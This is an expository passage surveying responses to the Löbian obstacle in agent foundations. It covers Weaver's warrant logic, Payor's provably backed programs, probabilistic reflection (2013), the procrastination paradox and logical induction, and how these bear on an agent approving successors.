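We can check that the axioms are safe by working upwards from zero. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so everything the logic proves is true when κ is 0 (assuming PA is sound). If κ is 1, the new axioms require only that the theorems are true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. So the theorems are also true when κ is 1, and by the same argument when κ is 2, and so on for every number.

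The agent's rule also changes, so that it takes an action only if it proves that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. The successor starts one step later and follows the same rule. If κ is 0, the agent has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the agent knows that the successor will act only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for κ steps after it starts, so the agent can infer that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 of those steps. The agent checks its own step directly, which makes κ steps in all. It can therefore approve a successor with the same logic and rule, and the design tiles.

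This method works only for some goals. "Never flood the valley" can be split into steps, but "finish the dam some day" can't, because any number of steps without an accident can still leave the dam unfinished. The agent also never proves that its successor will always be safe. We can conclude that it will, because the agent's theorems hold for every value of κ, but the agent can't. It doesn't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because its theorems must also be true when κ is 0.

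### Acting on what is warranted

Weaver's own proposal leaves provability unchanged and adds a second notion. A sentence is assertible, or warranted, if it has a perfect rational justification. Wφ means "φ is warranted". The axioms let an agent infer Wφ from φ, and they let W distribute over "and", "or" and "for every n". If φ → ψ and φ are both warranted, so is ψ. No axiom lets the agent infer φ from Wφ, and sentences that contain W need not obey the law of excluded middle ("A or not A").

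Both omissions are deliberate. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not warranted". If L holds, then L is warranted by the first axiom, which contradicts L. So L is false. An agent that could also go from WL to L would then conclude that L is not warranted, which is L itself, a contradiction. Without that step, this argument does not produce a contradiction.

One more axiom states that the other axioms are warranted. The system can then prove that everything it proves is warranted. The proof goes through a derivation line by line, using the fact that the axioms are warranted and each step preserves warrant. Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not forbid this, because the conclusion is Wφ rather than φ itself.

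Weaver then changes the rule for action so that whenever φ permits an action, Wφ does too. This settles all the cases above. If an assistant has proved A, then A is warranted, and the machine may act. If every instance A(n) is provable, then every instance is warranted, so the general statement is warranted. If either A is true or A is provable, then A is warranted in either case.

Acting on Wφ without being able to infer φ is safe for sentences of arithmetic if the underlying axioms of arithmetic are true. Weaver proves that the system then never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is warranted, or that it is warranted that it is warranted, and so on. But Weaver proves this from outside the system. He points out that the system's axioms still hold if we interpret W as true of every sentence, so the agent cannot prove of any sentence, even 0 = 1, that it is unwarranted.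 And if the underlying axioms are consistent but false, as when someone adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA, the system does prove that 0 = 1 is warranted.

The new rule deals with one reported theorem at a time. To build a successor that acts, an agent has to approve all of the successor's future judgements in advance, which Weaver regards as much harder. One way to avoid this is to let the successor think but not act, which turns it back into an assistant. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean that it must leave some parts of its code unchanged.

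If the successor must act, Weaver uses an endless list of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next by one. The first agent acts only if it proves that its action makes G warranted κ₁ times over, written as G with κ₁ W's in front. The second agent needs a proof with κ₂ W's. The first agent knows that the second will have such a proof, and whatever the system proves is warranted, which adds one more W. Since κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, the first agent has the κ₁ W's it needs. All the agents use the same logic.

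But ordinary natural numbers can't decrease forever, so the κ's must be nonstandard numbers, which the axioms of arithmetic allow but counting never reaches. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large unspecified number, and assumes without a separate proof that the soundness results carry over to this system. He finds a similar "nonstandard flavor" in the two 2013 constructions, and suspects that it is unavoidable unless the problem is changed.

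### Proving that proofs will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) is more recent and uses no unusual numbers. It addresses a toy problem of Slepnev's in which someone asks a program either "would you like some chocolate?" or "here is the source code of another program; do you accept it as your successor?" The program should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but every later successor must also take the chocolate.

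A program is good if it takes the chocolate and so does every later program in any chain where each program accepts the next. The natural design takes the chocolate and accepts a program Y exactly when PA proves that Y is good. It accepts its own copy only if PA proves that, for every Y, if PA proves that Y is good, then Y is good. When Y is a program that refuses chocolate, PA proves that Y is not good, so this implication amounts to □⊥ → ⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA doesn't prove this, so the program rejects its own copy.

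Payor changes the definition. A program is *provably backed* if it takes the chocolate and PA proves, of every successor it accepts, that the successor is provably backed. The definition refers to itself only inside a statement about what PA proves, so Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies a sentence that satisfies it. The new design takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is provably backed. This rule guarantees that the design is itself provably backed. PA proves this, so the program accepts its copy.

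The new design accepts the old design and every successor the old design accepted. The new design's self-referential definition may have many solutions, but Löb's theorem makes them all provably equivalent. A commenter therefore withdrew the objection that two programs built on different solutions would not trust each other.

On his website, Payor describes the program as one that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. It does approve the copy, but its approval now means less. The program can prove that any successor it accepts provably takes the chocolate, but not that the successor takes it, because for a successor that refuses chocolate this would again require proving PA's consistency. The program no longer needs to prove this to accept a successor. The old design was already safe if PA is sound, so the result lets the program approve a copy of itself but doesn't make any chain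 of successors safer.

Payor acknowledges that the result is narrow and says that a commenter had the idea thirteen years earlier. For example, one program accepts Y when PA proves that there is a proof that Y is provably backed. This program is harmless if PA is sound, but the new design rejects it. For the design to approve it, PA would have to prove □□φ → □φ for every Y, where φ is "Y is provably backed". When Y refuses chocolate, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥, and by Löb's theorem PA would then prove □⊥, its own inconsistency. The design works when the successor searches for proofs in the same way as the program that judges it, but an extra layer of provability makes it fail.

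According to Payor, the old program needed a single proof, of some fixed length, that all later proofs of any length were trustworthy. The new one only has to show that whenever a successor appears, there will be a proof of some length supporting it. He hopes this is a general principle but has no precise account of why it should work.

### Giving up introspection

Another approach is to prevent Löb's theorem from being derivable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) takes this approach for the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. If the box is read as "the agent knows that" or "the agent believes that", the conditions for Löb's theorem become familiar principles. The agent believes whatever it can derive. If it believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ, it believes ψ. If it believes φ, it also believes that it believes φ, which is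 called positive introspection and corresponds to D3. The agent must also be able to consider self-referential sentences, as people can.

S5, the standard logic of knowledge, meets all these conditions and also has the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows everything. KD45, the standard logic of belief, has the axiom that the agent's beliefs are consistent, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach keeps both axioms but replaces positive introspection with a weaker axiom, under which an agent that believes φ does not believe that it doesn't know φ. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in the resulting logic.

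But dropping introspection is not enough for the knowledge half. Let K mean "the agent knows that", and let S be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know S".

1. If KS, then S is true, so the agent does not know S. Hence ¬KS.
2. ¬KS is equivalent to S, so we have derived S.
3. What we can derive, the agent knows. Hence KS, which contradicts step 1.

This short argument, which philosophers call the paradox of the knower, uses the principles that what is known is true and that what is derivable is known, but not positive introspection. Ahrenbach's logic has both principles, and he insists that reflective agents can form sentences like S. His proof that Löb's theorem fails uses models that don't include such sentences, so it doesn't rule out a contradiction once they are added. The argument doesn't apply to the belief half of the logic, since nothing requires beliefs to be true.

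The remedy has another drawback for an agent that acts on proofs. Since PA proves D3, such an agent can give up introspection only if its reports of belief mean something other than "I have a proof."

### A dispute over what trust means

A LessWrong post titled *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle does not exist. Whether a logic proves only truths depends on what its symbols refer to, and no system of symbols can settle that by itself. A chess program that lacks the castling rule will reach false conclusions about the game, and we don't need Löb's theorem to explain why. Every agent that acts on its reasoning must already assume that the reasoning fits the world. The post compares this to David Hume's point that logic alone cannot justify our expectations about the future. On this view, an agent can make the same assumption about anyone else's proofs, so it can hand work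 to a subordinate and rely on the results.

In the discussion below the post, Abram Demski asked the author what the agent would do differently. If its assumption is "logic L is sound", it in effect reasons in a stronger logic, L plus that assumption. It can then trust agents that use L, but not agents that make the same assumption, such as a copy of itself. If the assumption is "L together with this very assumption is sound", Löb's theorem makes the agent inconsistent. And if the assumption plays no part in the agent's reasoning, as the author at first maintained, the agent is the same as the one in the 2013 draft, and the derivation still applies to it.

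The author answered that both agents could hold the stronger beliefs but accept only proofs in L from each other. Demski replied that the original problem was about delegating important tasks and relying on the successor to act before anybody has seen its proofs. If the first agent must also act only on proofs in L, it can't justify building the successor, so the original obstacle returns. If only the successor is restricted this way, the first agent has built something weaker than itself.

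By this point the disagreement was about what "trust" means. The author thinks a definition is bad if it implies that an agent doesn't trust itself, because an agent that distrusts its own reasoning will waste time on second thoughts. On this view, whether the successor acts on its proofs as it should is a separate problem. Demski takes trusting an agent to mean being willing to rely on it. If the agents in the 2013 draft are unwilling to rely on their copies, Demski considers that a flaw in the agents, not in the definition.

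Weaver's cases help separate the two positions. For an assistant that reports a proof, the author is right that a sensible rule for action solves the problem, and Weaver had already written one down. But the rule has to be part of the agent's design, and it doesn't cover a successor that will act on its own. Demski similarly said early in the exchange that the solutions in the 2013 draft change both the logic and the conditions under which the agent acts. Payor's program also works by changing what counts as approval. So the author had a point about definitions, since a different standard of approval can remove the refusal, but someone has to state the standard and show that the agent can meet it.

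Demski later conceded he was wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and noted that the 2013 draft claims only that Löb's theorem *seems* to present one. Another commenter suggested accepting the weaker kind of trust and wrapping each successor in a program that checks the successor's proofs before letting it act. That would be safe, but the checker would have to follow every proof the cleverer agent produced.

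All these proposals still require an agent to prove something about an action before taking it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) drop that requirement in *Understanding Trust* and study agents that maximise expected utility. They note Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities.

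## Probabilities for logical sentences, 2013

PA leaves many sentences undecided, and an agent that acts only on proofs has no basis for acting on them. Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought an agent should assign probabilities where it has no proofs. He also hoped such an agent could reason about itself more freely. No consistent logic can define truth for its own sentences, but a logic might still contain accurate statements about its own probabilities.

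Christiano took the idea to a week-long workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation where Yudkowsky worked. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky recalls that the participants spent the week showing that one version after another failed. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that seemed to work. MIRI released the result that March in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), with Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász as authors. The finished paper is titled *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*.

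### The reflection principle

A 1936 theorem of Alfred Tarski shows that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Suppose arithmetic had a formula True for which True('φ') ↔ φ held for every sentence φ, where 'φ' is the code number of φ. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence G would be equivalent to ¬True('G'), a version of "this sentence is false". Then G would be equivalent to its own negation, a contradiction.

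Christiano and his co-authors add a symbol P to the language of arithmetic so that sentences can mention probabilities. P(φ) is the probability that the assignment gives to φ, and P('φ') is the language's term for that number. They require the assignment to be coherent, which means there is a way to draw a model of the language at random so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in that model. The LessWrong post *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains coherence in detail. Coherence implies that theorems get probability 1 and that P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Contradictions get probability 0, as a comment on the *Walkthrough* shows. If q is a contradiction, then "q and q" and "q and not q" are both equivalent to q, so P(q) = P(q) + P(q).

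Coherence does not make the assignment right about itself. That is the job of the reflection principle, which holds for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.**

An agent that gives φ probability 0.7 is therefore certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The principle does not make it certain that this probability is exactly 0.7. The principle also implies a kind of converse. If the agent gives any positive probability to a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive.

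### A sentence about 30 per cent

Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." In symbols, let W be a sentence for which PA proves W ↔ P('W') < 0.3.

1. Suppose P(W) < 0.3. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that P('W') < 0.3, and that is W. So P(W) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose P(W) > 0.3. The agent is then certain that P('W') > 0.3, so it is certain that W is false. So P(W) = 0, another contradiction.
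3. Suppose P(W) = 0.3. The agent is certain that P('W') lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any other interval around 0.3. Every such interval has numbers on both sides of 0.3, so nothing follows about whether W is true.

The agent can therefore give W probability 0.3. It thinks there is a 30% chance that its probability for W is very slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is not. If the principle also covered exact values, the third case would fail too, because the agent would be certain that P('W') = 0.3 and therefore that W is false.

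The "tiny bit" is smaller than any positive fraction. Take a sentence G equivalent to P('G') = 0. If P(G) were above 1/n for some n, the agent would be certain that P('G') is above 1/n, and therefore that G is false. P(G) would then be 0, which is a contradiction, so P(G) must be 0. The agent is therefore certain that G is false, and so that P('G') is above zero. It is also certain that P('G') is below every positive fraction. Such a value exists only in a number system with infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive fraction. So the agent is certain of something false about itself, but the error is too small to show up in any measurement of its probabilities.

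### Why such an assignment exists

W is only one sentence, and the reflection principle has to hold for all sentences together. The proof that it can uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

The argument is easiest to see for W alone. Suppose an observer knows the agent's probability for W, call it x, to within any margin but not exactly. The observer gives W probability 1 if x is below 0.3, probability 0 if x is above 0.3, and any probability if x is exactly 0.3. The graph of the observer's answers runs along height 1 up to 0.3, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. An agent could be its own observer only where the observer's answer equals x, which is where the graph meets the diagonal. They meet on the vertical stretch, at 0.3. An observer who knew x exactly would answer 0 at that point, so the graph would have a gap in place of the vertical stretch, and the diagonal would pass through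 it without meeting the graph.

The proof for all sentences at once starts with the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to PA's theorems. For each P in this set, let f(P) be the set of assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P('φ') < b. By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to its own f(P) if f meets three conditions.

- f(P) is never empty. PA's axioms don't mention the new symbol, so we can take any model of PA and let the symbol stand for P's real values.
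- Mixing two members of f(P) in any proportion gives another member. If both give a statement probability 1, so does the mixture.
- f(P) behaves well at limits. Suppose a sequence of assignments approaches P. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the assignments late in the sequence also put φ strictly between a and b, so their observers are certain of this, and certainty carries over to the limit.

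Exact statements break the third condition because every assignment in a sequence may give φ a probability slightly different from its probability in the limit.

### Löb's proof with error margins

The Löbian obstacle came from a proof, so we can ask which step of that proof fails for a probability assignment like this. Stuart Armstrong asked this in April 2013, replacing "is provable" with "has at least a certain probability". To do this, he needed probabilistic counterparts of the three derivability conditions.

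- If the system proves A, it proves P('A') ≥ 1 − ε, for every ε above zero.
- The system proves that if A and "if A then B" are probable, B is too, with the doubts added. If they have probabilities of at least 0.97 and 0.96, B has at least 0.93.
- The system proves that if P('A') ≥ p, it is nearly certain that P('A') ≥ p − ε, for every ε above zero.

The last of these replaces D3 and carries the error margin from the reflection principle.

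Suppose the system proves "if P('Q') ≥ 0.9, then Q". If a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, the system would also prove Q. We can follow Löb's argument with numbers.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L equivalent to "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q".
2. Suppose that P('L') ≥ 0.96. The system gives step 1 a probability of at least 0.97, so it gives "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q" at least 0.93.
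3. By the condition with the margin, the system also gives "P('L') ≥ 0.95" a probability of at least 0.97.
4. Adding the doubts in steps 2 and 3 gives P('Q') ≥ 0.90. By the supposition about Q, Q follows.
5. The system has therefore proved "if P('L') ≥ 0.96, then Q".

In Löb's original argument, this stage reaches L itself, and the rest follows immediately. Here L uses 0.95, but step 5 uses 0.96. If P('L') lies between the two, the system can't conclude anything. Starting from 0.951 would narrow the gap, but closing it would require a margin of zero in step 3.

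A reader of Armstrong's post remarked that a gap in one proof does not rule out a different proof. But Armstrong also had a counterexample. Let F be a contradiction, so that the system proves ¬F.

1. By the condition on proven sentences, the system proves P('¬F') ≥ 0.6.
2. The system knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it proves P('F') ≤ 0.4.
3. It has therefore refuted "P('F') ≥ 0.5". Hence it proves "if P('F') ≥ 0.5, then F", whose first half is false.
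4. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities of at least 0.5, the system would have to prove F. But it refutes F.

The same argument works for any threshold above zero. PA can't take step 2 because, even given a proof of ¬F, it can't rule out a proof of F. The probabilities of F and ¬F, however, must sum to 1, so a high probability for one means a low probability for the other.

Armstrong's counterexample also explains why the margin can't be zero. With no margin, Löb's proof would work, and a system with the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 would prove a contradiction. One form of the theorem may still hold: if a system proves "if P('A') is above zero, then A", then A must be true. This would be a minor restriction, since nearly every sentence has a probability above zero once we allow for tiny errors.

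### What the result left undone

The fixed-point argument shows that a suitable assignment exists but not how to calculate it. No program can calculate one, for reasons that have little to do with reflection. A suitable assignment gives 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every sentence that PA refutes, and no program that always returns an answer can even put all the theorems above one half and all the refuted sentences below it.

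Christiano later asked whether a formula of ordinary arithmetic could define a probability assignment that is reflective about that formula. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs one, again using Kakutani's theorem. "Limit-computable" means that a program can keep revising its estimate for each sentence so that the estimates settle on the right value, though nobody can tell at any stage how far off they are. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four co-authors gave a procedure that a computer can run.

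No one showed an agent using the new logic to approve a successor, either. Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement that the Löbian obstacle would not count as resolved until someone had a computable version of the logic and had worked through a self-modifying agent that used it. Two difficulties appeared soon afterwards.

An agent that builds successors needs general statements about what they will conclude, and the new logic restricts these. The reflection principle holds for every sentence, and the agent is certain of each true statement of the form a < P('φ') < b. But it can't be certain of the principle itself. Suppose it were certain of both the principle and the coherence of its probabilities, and let G be equivalent to P('G') < 1. The agent could reason that if P('G') < 1, then by the principle it would be certain of G, so P('G') would be 1. It would therefore be certain that P('G') =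 1 and that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. But then, by the principle, it would be certain that P('G') is below 0.5, which is a contradiction. A later proof, by researchers who had hoped to build up self-trust in stages, shows that the agent can't assign even a small positive probability to the principle and coherence both holding. Weaver's machine had a similar limit, since it could prove every instance of a statement but not the statement itself.

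The second difficulty concerns choice. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's announcement, a reader tried the new probabilities on a version of five-and-ten. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1. Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth 9 on average. Action B pays 5. In this example, an agent that compares conditional expectations takes B, so the probability of A is 0. Inside the language, the probabilities of A and of "A and G" may still be positive infinitesimals. The reflection principle does not limit the ratio of two such numbers, so the probability of G given A can be above one half. If it is, A looks worse than B, and the agent takes B, as it expected. A reply suggested evaluating each action's payoff directly, without conditioning on the agent's taking it. This leads to the equilibria of classical game theory, in which two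 players of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma defect.

### The agent that always puts it off

Some readers had doubted the new logic from the start. A commenter on *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff* wrote that Löb's theorem is a proven result that goes against intuition, and that a claim that probabilities can do what certainties cannot sounds like luck. The suspicion was partly justified, because an agent that avoids Löb's theorem can trust its later self without an immediate contradiction, but it can also trust that self too much.

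Suppose a new agent wakes at each moment, forever, and they all want a button to be pressed at least once. Each follows the rule "press the button unless you can prove that a later agent will". The rule seems sensible because pressing is pointless if a later agent will do it. Agent n reasons in a theory Tₙ that extends PA, and Tₙ proves that the next agent's theory proves only truths.

1. Agent n considers agent n + 1, which will either press the button or not.
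2. If agent n + 1 doesn't press, then by the rule it has a proof that some agent after it will. Agent n trusts that proof, so some agent after n + 1 will press.
3. Either way, some agent after n will press. Agent n has now proved this, so it leaves the button alone.

Every agent reasons this way, so nobody presses the button. Each agent's theory proves that some later agent will press it. Because PA can check the argument above, the theory also proves, for each particular later agent, that this agent won't. Such a theory can be true only in a model with nonstandard numbers, which are larger than any number reached by counting, and the press must happen at one of these nonstandard times.

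Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved the general result, which Yudkowsky (2013) calls the Procrastination Theorem. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism avoids this problem because each agent vouches for the next only for a limited number of steps. Yudkowsky's note was one of seven short reports on a workshop that December, listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

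The paradox recurs in probabilistic logic. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, refers to a proof that Christiano's logic is vulnerable to it, and a short argument from the reflection principle shows how. Suppose all the agents use the same probability assignment P, and each presses the button exactly when P gives a probability below 0.99 that a later agent will press it.

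1. Suppose that for some n the probability of a press after agent n is below 0.99.
2. A press after agent n + 1 is also a press after agent n, so its probability is below 0.99 too.
3. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to the statement that this number is below 0.99. By the rule, it gives probability 1 to "agent n + 1 presses".
4. The probability of a press after agent n is therefore 1, which contradicts step 1.

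So the probability of a later press is at least 0.99 for every agent, and no agent ever presses the button. The margin of error that blocked Löb's proof doesn't prevent this, because the argument needs only the strict inequality in step 3.

The post studies a related device called a reflective oracle, an imaginary machine that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, even programs that consult the same oracle. Each agent must press the button if it is less than certain that a later agent will, and may press or not if it is certain. The only consistent probabilities make every agent certain of an eventual press, so the oracle's answers may lead all of them to do nothing.

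Some readers could not take the problem seriously because it needs an endless series of agents, and if there were a last agent, it would press the button. The post's defenders replied that even in the endless case, a person sees at once that the sure way to get the button pressed is to press it, and that a model of good reasoning should capture this.

Fallenstein proposed considering only goals for which very late actions matter very little, which does seem to remove the trouble. If the agents' probability of a later press is above 0.99, they give probability 0 to a press by any particular agent, so the press they expect comes later than any date one could name. An agent that values a press less the later it comes gains nothing from waiting for such a press, so it presses now. But the restriction excludes some goals that people have. For instance, it implies that a flourishing civilisation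 lasting some finite time is almost as good as one lasting for ever.

### Did anyone need a new logic?

One critic thought this research started from a false problem. People predict their own behaviour quite well despite Löb's theorem, and the critic had seen no argument that machines would be different. Programmers also routinely prove facts about programs, although no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. The critic thought the Löbian obstacle looked serious only because the people studying it hadn't considered concrete cases.

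The reply to the objection about people was that they don't predict themselves by formal proof, and that nobody understands how they do it well enough to write a program that does the same. Christiano's logic might be a step towards a method we understand. In a 2016 exchange on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, a MIRI researcher answered a similar objection by saying that the advanced systems MIRI had in mind did not need to resemble theorem-provers any more than people do, and that logic was a tool for studying them. This answer defends using logic as a model, but it also weakens the claim that Löb's theorem would hinder a real system.

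The critic suggested that an AI could use a program analyser to vet changes to itself. An analyser takes a program and a specification and returns a proof that the program meets the specification, a counterexample, or "unsure". If the answer was "unsure", the AI could try a different change. An analyser avoids the halting problem by checking conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for good behaviour, and it can run on its own code.

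A defender of Christiano's idea had written an analyser of this kind, which checks that instructions for a virtual machine receive data of the right type. The defender had worked out the structure of the proof in advance, and the analyser only filled in the details. It also never had to assert that its own proofs are sound, which an agent must do when it vouches for its future decisions. The critic answered that a theory that could settle every question would have no trouble with Löb's theorem, so anyone who can handle undecidability can handle Löb. But analysers cope with undecidability by leaving some questions unanswered. An agent that leaves open whether to trust a successor as capable as itself doesn't build the successor, which is the Löbian obstacle again.

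The critic's better suggestion was to prove that the old and new versions of a program are related in some way, such as behaving similarly enough. Analysts were already fairly good at such proofs, which don't require proving a logic sound. MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call program verification "absolutely crucial" for very reliable programs, but leave it out of their agenda mainly because many others already work on it.

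An agent that required only this kind of proof could immediately approve an exact copy of itself, since the copy behaves just as it does, but it would still have no proof that the copy's actions lead to its goal. The method is harder to apply to a successor meant to be smarter than its builder, because similarity to the builder is then the wrong thing to prove.

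## Logical induction, 2016: learning to trust one's later beliefs

No program can calculate the 2013 probability assignment, which has to be right about every theorem of PA from the start. Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor required their reasoner to be right about the theorems only in the long run. Each day it writes down a finite list of sentences with probabilities, which it revises on later days.

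Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, then so is "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ". A sentence is at least as probable as any sentence that implies it, so someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. But a person who hasn't worked out the digit would sensibly give φ a probability of about 10%. Earlier authors had suggested suspending the rule until somebody proves the implication, but that doesn't determine what the probability should be before then.

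### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and his co-authors treat probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a contract that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ, and must buy or sell any number of contracts at that price. Meanwhile a slow program lists theorems. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

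A trader is a program that produces a set of orders each day. Suppose that a contract on "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, one on "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and one on Goldbach's conjecture (an unproved claim about sums of primes) costs 98 cents. A trader might buy four contracts on the first, sell three on the second and one on the third, at a net cost of $2.47. Traders face two restrictions. They must be efficient, meaning that the time they take to write their orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. Their orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so that a small enough change in price changes an order only slightly. A trader's purchases can fall arbitrarily steeply as a contract's price rises towards 50 cents, but the trader can't buy a whole contract at every price below 50 cents and none at 50.

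PA neither proves nor disproves some sentences, so we need a way to value contracts that may never pay out. Each day, we consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that agrees with the theorems listed so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives a value to the trader's cash and contracts. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and assignments, are bounded below but not above.

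For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one contract a day. Once the sentence appears on the list, every contract is certain to pay $1, so the trader's gains grow by 50 cents a day without limit, while its possible losses never exceed what it spent before then. A trader can also exploit prices for sentences that PA never decides. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, then ten contracts on φ at 20 cents and ten on ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once "φ or ψ" is on the list. But a trader that keeps winning by placing ever larger bets, each of which might have lost, does not exploit the market, because its possible losses have no limit.

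**A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.** This weakens an older standard of rationality, which requires that a person never be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that they accept and that together guarantee a loss. The traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who violates them is open to one. But a bookie can make a Dutch book against you merely by knowing a logical fact that you don't, so only someone who knew all of logic would be completely safe. Logical inductors only have to avoid unlimited losses to bookies with limited computing time.

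### Finding the prices

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because the reasoner has to set prices that account for how traders will react to them. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would buy or sell at every price. The continuity rule prevents this, because a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

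The algorithm finds such prices for all sentences at once. A single trader's orders for the day mention only finitely many sentences. Consider a rule that raises the price of each of these sentences by the number of contracts the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. This rule is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either makes no trade in a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, and so makes no profit whatever turns out to be true. These prices may be irrational, but the program can search through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gain over all days is then at most $1.

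There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm combines them into one, including the first n traders from a list of them all on day n. It makes copies of each trader with loss limits of $1, $2, and so on, and shrinks the copies' orders by factors that add up to 1. The combined trader can lose at most $2. If any single trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited, so the combined trader would also exploit the market. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1 in total. Hence no efficient trader exploits the market.

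The 2013 proof also used a fixed point, but only to show that an assignment exists. Here a computer can carry out the search by brute force, though far too slowly to be useful.

### What the prices learn

If the price of a sentence kept swinging forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high, so every price converges. The limiting prices are coherent in the sense of the last section. Prices converge to 1 for theorems, to 0 for refuted sentences, and to a value strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes.

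These results concern only the limit, where a reasoner that waited for proofs could also give theorems probability 1. The next result concerns how early the probabilities become accurate. Suppose an efficient program writes out sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and PA proves each of them. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φₙ is so long that it appears on the list only long after day n. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though no proof covers all its inputs at once. For each n, running the program proves that its output on n is one of these three numbers. The price of this sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even though the run finishes long after day n. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying such sentences cheaply and waiting for the proofs.

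A logical inductor learns to trust PA in the following sense. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let Cₙ be the sentence "PA has no proof of ⊥ with f(n) or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, a finite check confirms each Cₙ, so PA proves it. An efficient program can write down Cₙ because the sentence contains the definition of f rather than the huge number f(n). Hence the inductor's probability Pₙ(Cₙ) approaches 1 for every computable f. Its probability for "PA is consistent", with no limit on proof length, stays away from both 0 and 1, since PA doesn't settle that sentence.

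A reasoner could match this result by assuming that every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction, but it would go on trusting inconsistent theories for a long time. A logical inductor can learn to distrust such theories. If an efficient program lists theories that are all inconsistent, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" also approaches 1, even when the shortest contradictions are very long. However, the trust it learns here is in PA, while the Löbian obstacle is about an agent's trust in its own reasoning.

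### Prices for sentences about prices

Because the market is a program, arithmetic can describe its prices, and the market prices those descriptions too. Suppose that an efficient program writes out sentences φₙ and bounds aₙ and bₙ, and choose margins δₙ above zero that shrink to zero and are also efficient to write out. Then there are errors εₙ, shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

- If Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval from aₙ to bₙ by more than δₙ, the price of "Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ and bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ.
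- If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval by more than δₙ, the price of that sentence is below εₙ.

The phrase "on every day" is weaker than it sounds, because εₙ could be larger than 1 for the first million days, and both statements would be empty during that time. The reflection principle of 2013 made the agent certain of such facts from the start, whereas a logical inductor learns them over time, for each sequence of sentences that somebody can efficiently write down.

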